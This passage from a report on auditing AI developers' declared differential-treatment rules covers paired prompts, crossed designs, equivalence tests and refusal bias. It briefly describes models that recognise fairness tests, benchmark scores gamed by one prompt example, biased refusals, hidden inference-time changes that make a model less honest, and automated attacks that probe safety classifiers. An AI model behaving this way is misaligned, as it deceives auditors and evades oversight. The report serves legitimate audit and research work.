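The numbers in the declaration determine how many requests the auditor needs to send. With 400 exploit requests from verified accounts, the random error on a rate of 90% is about 3 points either way, which is within the tolerance of 6. With 50 requests it is about 8 points, so the auditor could not distinguish a breach from random error. To check the spillover ceiling, the auditor could send 300 ordinary patching and review requests. If the classifier blocked none of them, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true block rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. If it blocked 18 of the 300,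 or 6%, the finding would be "declared but wider or stronger than described".

A developer might instead publish a weaker declaration, such as "We apply stricter safeguards to some users." This is true of the same rule, but an auditor couldn't use it to run most of the tests.

| Test | With the full entry | With the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request from two accounts | The auditor knows which accounts to open and what to switch on. | "Some users" could be anybody. |
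| Compare the gap with the declared size | Rates outside the tolerances are a mismatch. | A gap of 1 point fits as well as one of 90. |
| Compare unverified users of different nationalities | A gap above 3 points breaks the declaration. | One nationality could be the "some users". |
| Measure the effect on ordinary work | More than 1% of patching requests blocked is a mismatch. | "Stricter safeguards" covers any refusal on any subject. |
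| Switch off the responsible layer | The developer can disable the classifier and repeat the test. | The auditor does not know which layer to ask about. |
| Repeat the test after a change | The dates and version show which rule applied. | The sentence fits every version. |

Real documents contain sentences almost this weak. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted by these mitigations" while the company adjusted its policies and classifiers. This was adequate notice for customers during a pilot, but no audit result could have contradicted it.

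### What earlier schemes supply

The two security programmes already cover the trigger, the direction, the models and products, and the purpose. Anthropic also says that classifiers are the layer that interrupts security work, and lists tasks that every user can still do, such as reviewing code for security. It says approval changes only its cyber safeguards and not those for subjects such as biology, which an auditor could test. Chan thinks developers should name a responsible employee and define a target level of adherence, in numbers or in words. None of these documents includes a tolerance, a list of features that must not matter or a ceiling on spillover. Those three fields are this report's own additions, based on what an auditor has to measure.

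Older documentation schemes leave the same gaps. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that report a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. A model card can show that a system makes more errors for one group, but it has no field for whether anyone intended that difference.

The engineering association IEEE (2024) has published a standard on algorithmic bias, IEEE 7003-2024, which covers how to choose data for checking bias, the limits within which a developer has validated an algorithm, and ways to keep users from misreading its results. *The Bias Against Bias*, which IEEE wrote while the standard was a draft, describes the standard's central document, the bias profile. An organisation uses the profile to set out what a system is for and whom it affects, then decides whether to fix the system or stop using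 it. IEEE wants organisations to repeat this process regularly and whenever they move the system to a new context. A good bias profile could therefore supply an entry's purpose and help its author anticipate spillover. But the profile is mainly an internal risk assessment, and IEEE's account includes no expected effect size that an outsider could check the system against.

Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the group that wrote the standard, suggests that a difference in outputs is probably unwanted bias if nobody can trace it to task-relevant differences in the input. The exploit rule is hard to judge by this test because two users can send identical requests and differ only in verification status, and the developer and a blocked researcher would disagree about whether that status is relevant. The declaration at least records whether the developer considered it relevant.

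ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) comes closest to the distinction between designed differences and learned bias. It defines bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. It distinguishes desired bias, which a system needs to meet its objectives, from unwanted bias, which is not an intended part of those objectives. One of its examples of a positive effect, lawful or not, is a hiring system whose developers deliberately favour one gender to offset historical underrepresentation in the data.

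As a technical report, it describes good practice but imposes no requirements. Its distinction also depends on knowing the objectives, which developers rarely write down in enough detail to cover a particular gap.

### Why the date matters

Suppose OpenAI had responded to the smoking study by announcing that its models mention prescription medicines less often to 16-year-olds as a matter of policy. The announcement would match the data, because anyone could have written it after seeing the results. OpenAI would have labeled the gap as policy without giving any new evidence about its cause. If OpenAI had made the same announcement a month before the study, the results could have contradicted it.

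A developer can relabel a bias this way without being dishonest. OpenAI says that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with its spec, it treats this as a serious bug and changes the behaviour or the spec until they agree. Changing the spec is sometimes the right repair, but someone who reads only the current text cannot tell whether the rule shaped the model's behaviour or was written to match it.

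A late explanation may still be true. If the developer can produce design documents from before the audit, the auditor can report the difference as "deliberate but undeclared". The developer can also add an entry to the declaration before the next audit.

An early declaration can still be too vague to test. A developer could announce in January that answers "may vary with age, region and context" and cite this in June to explain any gap. The early date is useful only if the declaration also states how large the expected difference is and which features must not affect the answers.

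### Sealed declarations

Some entries would be risky to publish in full, such as a list of the signals a classifier uses to recognise exploit requests. The developer can still commit to the wording of these entries in advance without publishing it. The simplest way is to give a dated copy to the auditor or a regulator, much as developers already submit specs to the EU's AI Office. This works only if outsiders trust whoever holds the copy.

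A cryptographic hash reduces the need for that trust. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The developer adds a long random number to the entry, so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents by hashing the guess, then computes the hash of both together and publishes the hash. At the audit, the developer hands over the entry and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the developer has not changed the entry since publishing the hash.

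Anthropic has used cryptographic commitments of this kind in its process for disclosing security flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had discovered were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

A matching hash proves that a text existed, but not that it was the only one. A developer could publish hashes of two contradictory entries and reveal whichever suited the audit. To prevent this, it could number its sealed entries in a public index and show all of them to the auditor. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a US judge's proposal that courts publish a cover sheet for each sealed surveillance case, with some facts about the case but nothing that would alert the target. The developer's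 index could include a similar cover sheet for each entry, giving the date, the subject, the products and the responsible person.

Cryptography can also help show that a developer followed a sealed rule. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* presents a protocol that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. Its logs can assure the public that an automated system made all its decisions under the same policy. *Accountable Algorithms* calls the underlying standard procedural regularity, meaning that decisions follow announced rules applied consistently in each case.

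A proof like this could show that a classifier used the same threshold for every unverified account, but not that it gives a request in Swahili the same score as its English translation. The classifier could therefore apply its rules consistently and still have a learned bias.

### Specs for the whole system

Even a precise declaration is misleading if it covers only the trained model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, published in 2026 after the dispute over the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5, argues that training targets cannot guarantee how a deployed model behaves. A company can change the answers at inference time, when the model responds to a request, without changing the model or its spec. For example, a classifier could detect a sensitive question and switch on an instruction that makes an otherwise honest model less honest.

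Forethought thinks such changes are much easier to hide than changes to a training target. A company could add or remove them quickly and apply them to a single demographic group, political party or even person. Once a company has the tools, governments could press it to use them, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

Forethought's worry about detection is reasonable, because if a hidden change affected 0.03% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones. The auditor would still have to notice that those answers were worse than they should have been. An auditor who guessed the trigger could do far better by testing it directly, but the trigger is hard to guess when it could be a single user's identity.

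Forethought proposes two remedies. The first is a system spec, which describes how the whole system behaves, or a statement that the existing spec applies with equal weight to every deployment. The second is a pledge not to degrade or alter answers through undisclosed, conditional changes at inference time. Companies would have to prominently display the conditional changes they do disclose, and employees could reasonably blow the whistle on hidden ones.

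A system spec that lists conditional changes is more useful to an auditor than a statement extending the old spec. The statement would make a classifier that contradicts the spec a breach, but the auditor would still have to find the classifier. A list of entries like the exploit rule would show what to test. The pledge that no hidden conditional changes exist would do what no list can, by making any such change that an auditor traces to the inference layers a broken promise as well as an undeclared difference. OpenAI's existing commitment about system messages in its own products is much narrower, because it doesn't cover classifiers or changes to the model's internal activity.

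Outsiders cannot verify the pledge from outputs alone. Forethought concedes that the pledge would offer the same "rather weak" protection as model specs, and expects that third parties will eventually need to check it.

### Objections

Developers might object that declarations help people evade safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives a good version of this argument. Some automated attacks send a classifier many variants of a prompt and use each block to improve the next attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute has published one such method, which works against Anthropic's classifiers. An attacker learns much less from a slightly worse answer than from a visible block.

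This argument applies more to notifying users at the moment of refusal than to declaring the rule. Anyone who asks for exploit code from an unverified account will soon discover that the developer withholds it. Details that would help an attacker, such as thresholds and detection signals, can go in a sealed entry. Silence also has drawbacks, according to the same essay, because users cannot report false positives they never see and a developer can widen the rule without outsiders noticing. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic did not use silence for the seemingly more dangerous cyber requests if silence works better.

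Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, because most of the fields describe behaviour that a competitor could measure with a few accounts. OpenAI calls its spec "an interface, not an implementation", and an entry can follow the same principle. The developer has to name the layer but doesn't have to explain how it built the classifier or generated the training data. Where even the layer is sensitive, the developer could give auditors a fuller document than the public gets, as Chan suggests for government clients.

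The worry about creating legal evidence is harder to answer. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, offers clients "privileged bias testing" alongside help with writing an IEEE bias profile, which suggests that companies already fear what their own records might reveal in court. A written rule can expose a developer to legal claims, and a claimant can hold the developer to the spillover ceiling it declared. But a developer with no records cannot easily show that a difference was deliberate, limited and meant for a legitimate purpose. That may persuade developers to declare rules they are confident of defending, but it gives them little reason to declare the rules they doubt, which are the ones an auditor would most want to see.

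## How to design tests that separate a declared rule from its side effects

The exploit-code entry implies that verification will change how often a user gets detailed help, and that the user's language, name or nationality will not. An auditor who tests only the first prediction can confirm that the rule works without noticing that it works differently for different people. Testing both requires a particular arrangement of prompts. It also requires careful statistics, because it is harder to show that a feature makes no difference than that it makes one.

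### Paired prompts

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used paired prompts to test whether a patient's race or sex affects a model's medical judgement. They gave models short descriptions of patients in pain and asked how severe the pain was and what to prescribe. One version described a 38-year-old Black woman and another a White man of the same age, with every other word the same. If the answers differ systematically, the changed words must be the cause.

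The words that signal a person's group may also convey things the auditor did not intend. In some of the tests, only a name indicated the patient's race and sex. Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, rated the other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale than the White man's when he was called Greg Baker, but only 0.01 points higher when he was called Todd Walsh. An auditor who had used only "Greg Baker" could have mistaken an effect of that particular name for an effect of race or sex. Young and Matthews therefore recommend using several names per group. Dialects raise a similar problem, because rewording a request can make it vaguer or more alarming. Fluent speakers should check that both versions make the same request.

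When a rule is triggered by an account attribute, such as verification, the auditor can send the same text from a verified and an unverified account. The accounts should otherwise match in plan, settings and stored memory, and each request should start a new conversation, since earlier messages can affect the answer.

Models also give different answers to identical prompts, because they choose words partly at random. Some providers let the user set a seed, a number that fixes those random choices. Young and Matthews sent identical prompts with different seeds to measure this "noise floor". Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of these pairs. When the patient's race or sex changed as well as the seed, the decision changed in 18.8%. An auditor who saw only the second figure might have concluded that identity altered nearly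 one decision in five. Counting changed answers also doesn't show the direction of the changes, so the auditor should compare how often the model makes each decision for each group too.

### The crossed design

A single pair of inputs isolates one feature, so to separate a rule from its side effects, the auditor varies both the declared trigger and a feature that should not matter, and measures the model's output for all four combinations.

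Suppose a developer declares that its model refuses certain security requests from unverified accounts, whatever dialect of English the user writes in. An auditor prepares 1,000 requests in two dialects and sends every version from both kinds of account. The model refuses at these rates:

| | Dialect 1 | Dialect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | V₁ = 5% | V₂ = 5% |
| Unverified accounts | U₁ = 60% | U₂ = 72% |

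The auditor can calculate everything of interest by subtraction.

| Quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declared effect in dialect 1 | U₁ − V₁ | 55 points |
| Declared effect in dialect 2 | U₂ − V₂ | 67 points |
| Gap among users the rule should not reach | V₂ − V₁ | 0 points |
| Interaction (the difference between the two declared effects) | (U₂ − V₂) − (U₁ − V₁) | 12 points |

The rule works in both dialects, but it costs unverified users of dialect 2 an extra 12 points. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor needs the standard error, a measure of the random error in the estimate. If the 4,000 answers are independent, with n = 1,000 in each cell, it is

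SE = √[ V₁(1 − V₁)/n + V₂(1 − V₂)/n + U₁(1 − U₁)/n + U₂(1 − U₂)/n ]

or about 2.3 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 7.5 to 16.5 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The declaration does not cover a difference between dialects, so the finding is "declared but wider or stronger than described", and the auditor still has to trace the cause of the excess.

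The test needs verified accounts because the 12-point gap among unverified users doesn't, on its own, show whether the rule is involved. Suppose the model had refused verified users 5% of the time in dialect 1 and 17% in dialect 2. The gap would then be 12 points in both groups, and the interaction would be zero. The model would be refusing dialect 2 more often whether or not the rule applied, so the auditor would have little reason to suspect the rule.

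Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. If refusals rose from 5% to 50% in one dialect and from 10% to 55% in the other, the rule would add 45 percentage points in each, but it would multiply refusals by 10 in the first and 5.5 in the second. Percentage points suit most declarations because they reflect how many people are affected, but the developer should choose the scale before the test.

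Measuring an interaction precisely takes more prompts than measuring an average effect. In the example, the average declared effect is 61 points, give or take 2.3, while the margin of error on the interaction is 4.5. Matching the precision of the average would take four times as many prompts, so an audit just large enough to confirm a rule is usually too small to reveal its side effects.

Assuming independence is also a simplification, because the auditor put the same 1,000 requests into all four cells, and some requests are alarming in any dialect and from any account. A better calculation codes each refusal as 1 and each answer as 0, computes the interaction for each request, and averages the results. The standard error is then the standard deviation of those 1,000 values divided by √1,000.

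*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models with their compressed copies, reports that sample sizes based on how often answers change differ by factors of 2.3 to 14.7 from those based on independence. An auditor could use a small pilot run to find out which sample size to plan for.

The formula used to calculate uncertainty can also change a test's result. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) tested quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for proxy discrimination, in which a permitted rating factor stands in for a protected characteristic. Their test compares two statistical models fitted to the same prices. The standard formula treats the models as independent, which overstates the uncertainty, and the test flagged none of the insurers when it used that formula. With the corrected formula, it found a statistically significant effect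 at all 34, and at 16 the effect also exceeded the researchers' threshold for size. The data described zip codes and used estimates of race, so the results illustrate the method but don't establish whether any particular insurer discriminates.

Huang and Hooker also point out that a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price every time for the same customer. The same is true of a classifier with a fixed threshold. Repeating a request to such a system reveals nothing new, and the uncertainty comes from which requests the auditor happened to choose. An audit therefore needs many different requests. In their first study, Young and Matthews had 30 or 60 pairs for each patient identity, but only six medical cases. When they treated the case as the unit of analysis, the smallest p-value they could obtain was 0.031, too large to survive correction for seven comparisons. Their second study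 added 50 clinician-written cases.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equal treatment

Suppose the auditor had sent only 100 requests in each dialect from verified accounts, and the model had refused 5 in one dialect and 9 in the other. The 95% interval for the gap would run from about −3 to +11 points. Because this interval includes zero, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the data would also be consistent with a gap of about 11 points.

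Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that reporting a non-significant result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. There may be no meaningful difference, or the sample may be too small or too variable to detect one. If an audit makes this error, a developer could get a clean result just by testing less. With very large samples, however, Huang and Hooker note that a significance test will flag any gap at all, including one well within acceptable limits.

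An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a gap large enough to matter. The usual version is the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists. The auditor first sets a margin, δ, equal to the smallest gap that would matter, and does so before collecting data. One test then asks whether the data rule out a gap of δ or more in one direction, and the other asks the same about the opposite direction. If d is the measured gap, the model passes at the 5% level when both of these hold:

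(d + δ)/SE > 1.645 and (δ − d)/SE > 1.645

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −δ and +δ. In the crossed example, the measured gap among verified users is zero, with a 90% interval of about ±1.6 points, so the data rule out a 2-point gap.

That pass took some luck. With 1,000 prompts per group and a refusal rate of 5%, a model with no true gap would pass only about a third of the time, because random error would usually push the measured gap too far from zero. The number of prompts needed per group is roughly

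n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

where p is the refusal rate. The 1.645 comes from the 5% one-sided tests. The 1.282 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing a model that has no true gap. For a 2-point margin at a 5% refusal rate, n is about 2,000.

Halving the margin to 1 point raises the required sample size to about 8,100. The sample size also depends on the refusal rate. The exploit-code entry allows block rates among unverified accounts to differ by at most 3 points across languages and nationalities. If the model helps 3% of those accounts, as declared, the auditor needs about 550 prompts per group. If it helped 40% of them, the auditor would need about 4,600 per group.

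The result depends heavily on the margin. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated an audit of one dated version of GPT-4.1 a year later to see whether the effects of features such as sex, origin and university had changed in an investment task. The researchers could rule out a change in five of the nine effects with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, but in none with a margin of 0.10. An auditor who chose the margin after seeing these results could have reported either one. The declaration should therefore set the margin and explain why a smaller gap would not matter.

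Drug regulators adopted equivalence tests to decide whether two medicines work alike. Huang and Hooker argue for using them in fairness audits because the tests put the burden of proof on the firm. They propose three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. With a limit of 3 points, the gap among verified users in the crossed example passes. The gap among unverified users fails, because its 90% interval runs from 8.5 to 15.5 points. The audit with 100 requests per dialect produced insufficient information, and its report should give that as the result.

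### Correcting for many comparisons

A thorough audit checks many features, and some will appear to matter by chance. An auditor who tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

Two procedures are commonly used to limit false alarms when an audit runs many tests. The Holm procedure limits the chance of any false alarm. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, flagging results until it reaches a p-value that is too large. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m, and flags everything up to that point. Holm suits an audit in which even one false accusation would do serious harm, while Benjamini-Hochberg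 suits a broad search for problems that someone will investigate further.

The auditor also has to decide which comparisons to group together when correcting for multiple testing. Across the 1,386 comparisons in their second study, Young and Matthews found 25 with an uncorrected p-value below 0.05. None remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the whole study, but six did when they applied the Holm correction separately to each group of seven comparisons. All six showed a higher pain rating or more opioids for a Black patient than for the White man. For example, with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to the White man. A developer and a critic could each accurately cite a different correction, so the auditor should choose the grouping in advance. The auditor can put the gaps named in the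 declaration in a small primary group and report everything else as exploratory.

Equivalence tests need different treatment. If a developer claims that all 20 features pass, each test can stay at the 5% level, because a single failure defeats the claim. But a model with no gaps would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent and each had 80% power. Giving that model an 80% chance of passing all 20 requires roughly twice as many prompts, about 4,200 per group instead of about 2,000 in the earlier example.

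### When sameness is the wrong benchmark

All these tests assume that the auditor knows which features should make no difference, but sometimes a difference is correct. For example, regulators have approved some medicines only for adults, so the smoking study would have been a worse guide to good behaviour if it had rewarded models for giving 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds the same advice about them.

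Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has largely ignored cases where groups should be treated differently. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group alike. In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, Claude answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, which is false. A paired test would score that answer as fully consistent.

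Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, which have a factual answer, from normative ones, which depend on values. One descriptive question asks whether a clothing shop that bans headwear may turn away an applicant for wearing a baseball cap or a hijab. Under US law the shop may have to accommodate the hijab, so treating the two alike is a mistake. A normative question asks which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful. Its answer key reflects the view that assumptions matching a stereotype do more harm, so someone who rejects that view can reasonably reject the score. A third kind of test compares, for example, the jobs a model gives to men and women in stories, without specifying whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Wang and colleagues consider these tests too vague to show whether a difference is desirable.

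Their own benchmark has eight parts, each with 1,000 questions on which the groups differ and 1,000 on which they do not. Let A be the number of questions of the first kind on which the model correctly picks out the right group, and W the number of the second kind on which it wrongly picks out either group. The two scores are

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + W)

DiffAware measures the share of real differences between groups that the model recognises, so a model that always treats groups alike scores zero. CtxtAware measures how often the model is right when it treats groups differently. Suppose a model recognises 700 of 1,000 real differences but also treats groups differently in 300 cases where no real difference exists. Both scores are 0.70. If a more cautious version recognises only 300 real differences and makes 50 such errors, its CtxtAware rises to 0.86 and its DiffAware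 falls to 0.30. Whether that is an improvement depends on the task.

GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established benchmarks that reward treating groups the same, but seldom reached 0.75 on the new measures. Four prompts telling models to be unbiased lowered DiffAware in nearly every case. With such a prompt, a model that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented would deny that either sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. The models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the conflict between the two measures doesn't depend on the models. The questions were multiple-choice, and four of the eight parts were explicitly based on the United States.

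A high score on a sameness benchmark may not show that a model generally treats groups the same. Developers routinely report scores on BBQ, one of the two established benchmarks. *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt raised a small Qwen model's BBQ accuracy from 79.9% to 99.0% without making the model fairer.

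To test a declared rule, an auditor can include both requests on which the groups should get different answers and requests on which they should get the same answers. For a rule about teenagers, the first set might cover medicines with age limits and the second algebra homework. A model that treats teenagers differently in both sets has applied the rule too widely. In normative cases, the declaration has to specify which answer counts as correct, because testing cannot settle that.

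### How the instrument shapes the verdict

Audits of the same kind of decision often disagree about whether models favour or penalise women and minority applicants. Martin Lukk's 2026 benchmark on charitable aid suggests that the test format is one reason. The same models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side.

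Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Like the crossed design, their main test measured an interaction, but it varied the format of the question instead of the trigger. The gap between Black and White applicants changed by 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

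That interval is wide enough to contain a reversal of the size Lukk reported, so the researchers relied on equivalence tests. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the published one, which was 0.067 places in a list of four. For lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to rule this out. The researchers disclose that the hiring result needed extra data, which they decided to collect after seeing the first estimate.

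They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check that their method could find them. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. The check is therefore much more reassuring about large disparities than about small ones like those in dispute. Auditors rarely include a check like this, although it is one of the few ways to show that a null result comes from the model and not from a method too insensitive to detect a disparity.

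Several features of the test itself affected the answers. The model ranked the candidate listed first 0.11 places higher on average. In standardised terms, this effect was nearly twice the largest demographic effect on the rankings, although the difference between the two was within random error. An auditor can cancel the effect of list order by listing each group in each position equally often.

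Side-by-side pairs had a more serious weakness. When four applications differed only in the names, the models gave all four the same rank every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so we can't tell from the ties whether race affects the rankings. When asked to describe the purpose of the request in their own words, models called 89% of these sets a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of sets in which the applications also varied in quality and none of the applications shown singly. It is therefore best to send paired prompts separately or hide them among others that differ in ordinary ways.

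Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false result. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but they had mistakenly assigned names in a way that gave Black applicants weaker applications. When they compared scores for the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. Anyone who analyses a subset of a crossed design should check that each cell still contains the same requests.

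The pain study had a similar problem at first. In a pilot, the description included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Those two models appeared perfectly fair because they were not making a judgement. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main tests.

The equivalence results depended on the outcome measured. Every difference in rated pain was within one point on the ten-point scale, and on the clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 were within a quarter of a point. The evidence for equivalence was weaker for opioid decisions. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the researchers could not show equivalence for 9 of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid. With a margin of 5 points, they could not show it for 68. In their smaller first study, they could not exclude differences of about 20 points. In 9 of the 17 configurations,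 the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to be offered one more often. A test should include borderline cases, where a bias could change the decision.

The choice of model affected the results far more than the patient did. The share of responses giving the White man the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Switching on reasoning also changed pain ratings and prescribing in several models. Audit results for one configuration therefore can't be assumed to apply to another, even when both use the same weights.

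Equal decisions can hide other inequalities. Ai2's *FairStress*, a benchmark from October 2026, contains 300 scenarios in which a model chooses between two people, such as candidates for an engineering job or patients who need the last dose of a scarce drug. After swapping the candidates' identities, the researchers add an argument for one candidate, such as a claim that a senior leader prefers Candidate B, and pair it with an equivalent argument for the other. These variations produce more than 13 million test cases.

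The models behaved almost symmetrically when prompts contained no demographic information, and less so as the candidates' identities became more explicit. The same argument could be more likely to change a decision when it favoured one group than when it favoured another. Models also explained their decisions differently when prompts included demographic information, and Ai2 found differences in their internal activity. A lender that checked only approvals would miss a model that, when someone objects, defends a strong application from one group but abandons an equally strong one from another.

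Two papers look for inequalities in the wording of answers. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) measures whether models justify identical decisions differently for different groups. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) considers answers that are equally available to users but not equally confident. One user might be told "You should take the lead on visible projects" while another is told to consider, if appropriate, taking on more responsibility. Comparing refusal rates would not reveal this difference. A declaration should therefore name the outcomes it covers, and an auditor should measure at least one outcome other than refusals, such as how complete the answers are.

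Ai2 designed FairStress around what it calls symmetric fairness, which means applying the same criteria and the same resistance to persuasion whichever group benefits. Ai2 acknowledges that an approach based on equity might treat historical discrimination as relevant. One of the benchmark's arguments is that a candidate's group has historically been overlooked. A model that gives this argument more weight for a Black candidate than for a White one fails the benchmark, but it could be following a policy its developer chose. Unless the developer has declared that policy, an auditor can report the asymmetry but not whether it is a fault.

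### Passing on average

A declared rate with a tolerance can hide a gap between groups, as SpecEval's overall adherence scores can. In the crossed example, if one unverified user in ten wrote in dialect 2, the overall refusal rate for unverified users would be 61.2%. If the developer had declared a rate of 60% with a tolerance of 3 points, the model would pass, even though its refusal rate for unverified users of dialect 2 is 72%.

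The same thing has happened with deployed hiring tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used their play to recommend them or not. US guidance flags a group's selection rate if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of 0.90 is above the 0.80 threshold, and every other group passed too.

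The researchers then tested each position separately. They compared the two selection rates with a z-test, which divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and s is the groups' combined selection rate. A position counted as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The researchers suggest that the uncorrected figure may be equally relevant to enforcement, since a regulator may investigate a single employer.

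In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains that if a model favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, "the averages would look balanced". This is an interaction between race and position. To catch the same problem in a chatbot, an audit can report a rule's effect separately for each language, product and subject that the declaration covers, and set a tolerance for each one as well as for the total.

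Splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each part, which brings back the problem of non-significant results. Suppose a position has 30 applicants from each of two groups, and the model recommends 58% of one and 42% of the other. The ratio is 0.72, well below four-fifths, but z is only about 1.2, so the position counts as having no adverse impact. The study also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, and most applicants had not reported it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect their figures to understate the problem. Someone auditing a chatbot, by contrast, can write more prompts for any language or subject where the first round was too small to reach a verdict.

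## Refusal policies and user tiers

Refusal rules and user tiers are the designed differences that auditors encounter most often, and both can hide unintended ones. A model may apply a refusal rule more readily to some people than to others. A tier can treat all its users alike but exclude most of one group.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

In 2024 the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which often declined to explain how to do something illegal or to argue for a divisive political position. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, tested whether these refusals depended on the user. They opened each conversation with a short self-introduction, followed it with a sensitive request, and had another model judge whether the answer did what the user wanted. The clearest results came from political requests, which GPT-3.5 refused at these rates:

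| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Request for a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

The model was more likely to refuse people who asked for a position they seemed to disagree with than people who asked for one they seemed to share. An audit that sent equal numbers of both kinds of request and reported one refusal rate per group would have missed this almost entirely, because the average rates are 56% for conservatives and 58% for liberals.

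The model would have refused ordinary users far less often, because the researchers kept only requests that it had refused for some but not all of 22 trial users.

GPT-3.5 also reacted to politics that users had not stated. To measure this, Li and colleagues listed how often the model refused each request from a given user, then correlated that list with the average lists for declared conservatives and declared liberals:

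score = correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals

A higher score means the model treated the user more like a conservative. Scores rose with the user's age and were higher for White users than for Black, Hispanic or Asian-American users. They were also higher for fans of American football teams with more Republican supporters, with a correlation of 0.42 across teams. A developer might reasonably want a model to avoid one-sided political arguments, but would probably not want this to depend on which team the user supports. This looks like a learned bias within a designed refusal rule, although the researchers could not tell whether the model itself or a separate filter was refusing.

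Their results for illegal or otherwise restricted information are weaker. The model refused women more often than men, and Asian-American users more often than other ethnic groups. But each group consisted of only five introductions, which ChatGPT wrote as a set. The women's introductions also mentioned their gender, while the men's did not. When the researchers compared two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, refusals of restricted information differed significantly between the sets, so some of the gaps between groups may come from particular biographies. Refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between sets.

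The way an auditor counts refusals can also change the result. GPT-3.5 gave minors the fewest stock refusals, such as those beginning "I'm sorry", because it tended to change the subject instead. A keyword search for these phrases would have made the model look most permissive with minors.

### Worse answers without a refusal

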